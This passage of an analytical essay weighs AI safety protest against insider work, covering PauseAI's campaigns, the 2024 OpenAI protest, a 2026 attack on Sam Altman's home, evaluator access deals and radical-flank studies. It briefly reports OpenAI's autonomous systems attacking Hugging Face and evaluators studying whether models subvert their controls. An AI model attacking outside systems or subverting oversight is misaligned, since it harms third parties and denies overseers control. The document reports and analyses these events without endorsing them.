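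Ngo said that he was exaggerating both pictures. He thought public advocacy for strong governance could be valuable, and asked campaigners to look for ways to do it that kept the first future possible. One reply was that the problems in environmentalism had taken at least five years to build up, and AI might not leave that much time. Elmore's post gives another partial answer, that advocacy draws on different skills and so brings in people, including her, who were never going to do alignment research. But recruiting campaigners doesn't stop researchers from leaving. Ngo's reply depends less on company decisions than the other replies to Elmore do, because a researcher who feels insulted can leave without anyone ordering a boycott.

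### Fear for job prospects

Elmore suspected that many people who spoke of relationships were really thinking of their careers. In October 2023, the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought her together with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had joined her protest at Meta with a sign that read "Careful Now". He chose those words partly because he couldn't think of much else that he fully believed and that would fit on a sign.

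He had come to agree with her that pausing was better than not pausing, but he wasn't convinced that campaigning for a pause would leave the world better off. Politics seemed so chaotic to him that he couldn't tell whether a given push would help or harm. He also admitted that he disliked slogans, and by the end he thought that the reluctance of people like him to consider advocacy might be irrational by their own standards. He said that all this didn't make him want to campaign himself, though it did make him want somebody to do it.

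Elmore said the biggest obstacle to advocacy was probably people's belief that it would hurt their job prospects. She had no idea how true the belief was and suspected that people found it convenient. She thought they worried that the labs wouldn't like protests. Miles called this "straightforward cowardice". He acknowledged that there was a case for staying involved and keeping access, but it sounded to him like a justification people had come up with afterwards.

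Others have reported the same fear. In 2025, a technical researcher who works with the labs when doing so improves safety wrote that the policy professionals he met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause.

Elmore said she didn't know whether protesting closes off jobs at a lab. If it does, then labs do punish people for hostility, and part of the critics' second premise is true. If it doesn't, the fear of losing those jobs is groundless, and the wider worry about access loses some support. A self-interested motive is a reason to check a person's argument more carefully, but people can be afraid for their careers and still be right about the labs.

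### The OpenAI protest of February 2024

Elmore planned her protest at OpenAI about six weeks ahead, as a general demonstration. Then in January OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and news followed that it was taking on the Pentagon as a client. Elmore made ending that relationship her "small ask", the topical demand that gives reporters a story, and kept a pause as her larger demand.

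On the evening of 12 February, dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's office as staff were leaving work. They openly pleaded with engineers to quit, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. Elmore told the reporter that OpenAI's promises did not bind it. Sam Altman had boasted in June that the board could fire him, and in November it turned out that the board couldn't.

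Elmore had explained beforehand to The Inside View why she was aiming at employees. OpenAI's staff, she said, had high pay, interesting work and the admiration of people around them. A small group of protesters could not change the pay or the work, but might reduce the admiration enough to sway someone who was undecided about a job. Her host, Michaël Trazzi, doubted this, saying that the staff had united under worldwide attention during the board crisis and that stigma might only make them angrier. Elmore replied that many had seemed hurt by the criticism because they wanted to be the good guys.

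Stigma works by making a relationship less comfortable, so Elmore can't use it and also maintain that protest leaves relationships unchanged. She can still say that these relationships matter less than the pressure, but that denies only the critics' third premise. Stigma is also hard to reconcile with her Tyson comparison, because if the Humane League persuaded everyone in the animal movement that decent people don't deal with Tyson, the Good Food Institute would have nobody to send to the company.

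Alexander's point about shame also applies here. Elmore hoped to reach OpenAI's staff because they cared what safety people thought of them. For the same reason, Alexander expected such campaigns to favour companies whose staff did not care. Elmore's best response would be that a stigma can attach to the work and not only to one employer. Grace gives the example of human cloning, which hardly any country pursues even though no explicit agreement between them forbids it. A single protest at one company falls far short of creating a norm that strong.

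Who protesters organise with can matter as well. Elmore ran the event with No AGI, the name Sam Kirchner used for organising protests before another group, Stop AI, was founded. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, PauseAI US said that it had been the main organiser in 2024 and had kept the protest lawful and nonviolent. It forbids even figurative language that someone could take as a threat. Outsiders may not distinguish between the groups as carefully. After somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, introduced the two organisations together as anti-AI groups facing questions.

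After the protest, one participant, Mikhail Samin, objected to its publicity in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024). The dispute involved two problems. One was that Elmore's first press release said OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that sets out its mission, when it had changed only its usage policy. She found the error before the event, spent hours correcting copies and told the protesters. Samin accepted that this was an honest mistake.

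He objected that the corrected version still said OpenAI had dropped its military ban and then taken the Pentagon as a client, without describing the work. The known projects were open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans, and the policy still prohibited using the models to develop weapons. A usage policy binds a company's customers, so the old wording would not have stopped OpenAI from signing a separate contract with the military. The next day, three participants told Samin they were surprised to learn all this.

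Elmore answered that it hadn't occurred to her that people would assume the work involved weapons. She added that a flyer has little room and that harmless work for the military could lead to something worse. She conceded that she should have removed language implying that OpenAI had been hypocritical. Samin said he had warned her in January that the wording could mislead, and quoted his messages. They disagreed about what else they had said to each other.

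The wording misled by leaving things out, and VentureBeat repeated the sequence of events without describing the work. The public exchange doesn't show that Elmore meant to deceive anyone. One commenter found the flyer significantly misleading but declined to judge her intent, while another thought the whole affair was overblown. Samin had encouraged people to attend and thought the protest had otherwise gone mostly well.

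No one arguing about the flyer reported that OpenAI had cut off a safety researcher because of it. The losses they described were on Elmore's own side. One person who had attended an earlier PauseAI protest skipped this one because of its message, and worried that organisers would count attendees as supporters of causes unrelated to a pause.

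## Evidence on outside pressure and labs' cooperation

In 2023, neither side could name a lab that had become more open, or shut safety researchers out, because of a protest. Elmore expected attempts to influence labs from within to fail, and public pressure to make labs more willing to accept evaluation. Her critics expected pressure to make labs stop cooperating, do safety work for show, and hold the whole field responsible for its most extreme members. The three years of protest since then provide some evidence about these predictions, but there is no way to know how labs would have acted without the protests.

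### Access after three years of protest

The labs kept cooperating with outside evaluators. In February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot exercise run by METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC's evaluation work. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. By February, Elmore had led protests outside two of the four companies, and in March she spoke at a protest outside a third, Anthropic.

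Anthropic went further in October, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and a workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether training encourages this. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

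This evidence is hard to reconcile with the fear that protest would end the labs' cooperation with safety researchers. It does not rule out that the labs would have cooperated more, or sooner, if nobody had protested.

Elmore's prediction was only somewhat more accurate. She imagined labs begging for evaluations, which would have let evaluators set conditions. In practice the labs kept most of that power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to the report, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate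 other AI developers". However, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Sam Altman had promised employee-like access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it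 may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The choice of evaluators raises a further doubt. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time and the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Elmore had been complaining about this sort of closeness since 2023. But METR has not behaved like an evaluator chosen for leniency. Its November assessment alarmed enough people that some called for new regulation of AI systems that build better AI.

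The anonymous lab researcher feared in 2023 that public pressure would push labs toward safety work done for show and away from technical work that outsiders can't follow. That prediction fails for Apollo's questions about subversion, which are among the most technical in the field. It fits Altman's pledge better, since the pledge drew the attention in September but the programme that arrived in November was much more modest.

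### Why the labs opened up

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions. Anthropic also cites a commitment it made the previous month and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its programme as a way to meet the same accord.

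Protest is not among these reasons, but that alone proves little, because a company has no wish to credit people who want to stop its work. The order of events is more informative. In the summer of 2026, details emerged of how OpenAI's own autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The news alarmed the field, and according to NPR, Altman made his promise after it and after Anthropic had announced a similar programme. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) used the same incident to argue that evaluators need to be present during development, because testing the finished model could not have caught it.

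Rivalry also mattered. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's and remarked that "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". He seems to be right as far as legal compulsion goes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks, and proposes a federal law that would add independent evaluation. A company that expects such a law has a reason to start early and help shape the practice. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the disruption that one of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview, had caused in cybersecurity as a reason for mandatory testing.

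Persuasion by insiders is harder to trace. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, two months before the pledges, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. But Amodei and several other senior figures also signed, so it is difficult to say whether the staff persuaded their bosses or followed them.

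Elmore's argument depended on public distrust, and protest was only one way to produce it. By September the public was worried about catastrophe, and the labs became more willing to let evaluators in, as she had predicted. Much of the pressure seems to have come from OpenAI's own systems. Protest organisers were already in place when this warning shot came, as Elmore had wanted, but nothing in the labs' explanations or the reporting shows that the organisers changed the labs' response.

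### The attack on Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous couple of years. He had also written online about existential risk from AI.

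PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in AI safety also quickly condemned the attack, while many strangers on Reddit and Instagram cheered it.

The attack on the head of OpenAI was a strong test of the idea that labs treat safety people as one group, because the suspect had spent time in a protest group's chat. Seven months later, OpenAI invited four safety organisations into its offices, the largest expansion of access evaluators had ever had there. If the attack reduced evaluators' access at all, it didn't reduce it enough to prevent this expansion.

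Protest groups have had more trouble escaping one another's reputations. Even on the EA Forum, where readers know the field, someone commenting on Elmore's donation appeal blamed PauseAI for activists who had disrupted a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The commenter apologised after learning from a friend that the activists were from Stop AI. Elmore replied that Stop AI's founders had basically stolen her group's name after she "kicked the founders out of PauseAI" for wanting to do illegal things and disruptive stunts. This is her own account, but it fits PauseAI US's rules. It also shows a protest leader accepting the loss of members, and confusion with Stop AI, to maintain a distinction that her critics doubted outsiders would notice.

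In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had purportedly made. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, and that both groups condemned violence.

The Center for AI Safety, a more established research and advocacy nonprofit, parted with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording. Transformer does not report that any lab demanded his removal. The center acted to protect its own reputation, so fear of being associated with such rhetoric can harm an organisation even when the labs do nothing.

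### Whether radicals hurt moderates in public

Labs can distinguish METR from Stop AI, but the public may not. Social scientists have tested whether a movement's radicals make people think less of its moderates. The best-known experiments favour Elmore's position, though they also raise a complication for her own organisation.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants first read about one group, and the researchers varied its agenda and tactics separately. In the versions with radical tactics, for example, animal activists doused meat trucks in blood, or climate activists threw stones at the cars of oil company employees. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

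Radical tactics by one group raised average support for a more moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a different scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation. The radical group lost far more support than the moderate group gained, falling from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal experiment. Support for the wider cause did not measurably change. Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect, in which the moderate group looks less extreme beside the radical one and people identify with it more. They caution that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast effect more likely.

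A radical agenda without radical tactics did not increase support for the moderates in either experiment. PauseAI has a radical agenda but holds lawful protests, so these results suggest it would do little to make a group like METR look reasonable. Stop AI, whose founders Elmore expelled from PauseAI, might make both METR and PauseAI look more reasonable.

Evidence from a real campaign supports the same conclusion. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) studied the week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked the M25 motorway around London. YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample before and after the campaign, and 1,415 people answered both times. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just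 Stop Oil had grown more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (by 0.09 points for each point of awareness, p = 0.007). They did not become more supportive of climate policies, where the estimate was slightly negative but not statistically significant. The COP27 climate summit took place over the same days, so some of the overall rise may not be due to the protest.

Other researchers have failed to find the effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which reading about actions such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure lowered support for the activists and for policies like a carbon tax, and did not increase support for a moderate group. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that radicals increased support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, but only lost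 support themselves in an American one with 455. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from the newest study, which showed British adults articles drawn from two years of news about disruptive protests.

These studies suggest that radicals seldom do moderates much harm with the public and sometimes help them a little. But none of the studies concerns AI, and they all measure opinion. A lab that opens its systems to an evaluator risks leaks and embarrassing findings, which survey participants don't face when they express more support for Friends of the Earth. The access agreements are therefore much better evidence than any of the experiments for the claim that hostility makes labs less cooperative.

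### What quiet work has won

Some influence from within has arrived, contrary to Elmore's other prediction that it never would. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version as METR's updated review anticipated. In the July statement, senior lab figures also said they wanted the means to slow down.

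These gains concern what labs disclose and what they say they would accept. The record supports Elmore on the pace of development, which matters most to her. The July signatories asked for tools to slow AI if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow it now. Meanwhile, Anthropic has been using AI to speed up its development of new models.

Defenders of the inside game reply that much of its success is invisible. A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, made this argument in a 2026 post, estimating that 70% of the organisation's work consists of things like private memos to a single policymaker. The co-founder at first delivered an urgent message at meetings regardless of what the official needed, but came to think this can ruin the relationship in a government where only three or four people matter and all know each other. The co-founder found it works better to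 help officials with their current work until they start asking for advice. CeSIA used this approach to help add questions on whistleblower protection and thresholds for severe risk to an international reporting framework for AI developers.

CeSIA's success is a good example, but it concerns ministries rather than labs. Elmore objects to dependence on labs and lobbies Congress herself, so the example does little to justify taking a job at Anthropic. The co-founder also conceded that outside pressure may have helped insiders gain some of their access. A commenter who works on AI policy in France doubted that CeSIA had caused the outcomes at all, and added that bad work of this kind goes uncorrected because nobody sees it. One clumsy insider could close a channel for everyone, much as Elmore's critics had said protesters could.

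Quiet work may have had a larger drawback. Transformer argues that by staying behind the scenes, the AI safety community left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals have filled. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, over 75 times PauseAI US's fundraising goal for 2026. The industry would surely have spent heavily on lobbying even against a large protest movement, since regulation threatens its profits, but such a movement could have given legislators a reason to resist that lobbying. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that show up will shape the result.

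The commentator Anton Leicht doubts that AI safety should try to become a popular movement. He thinks its main assets are the credibility of its experts and the vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also worries that a movement which takes up everyone's complaints about AI, from data centres to children's safety, would drop the issue of extinction. A 2025 survey by Seismic gives this worry some support, since existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.
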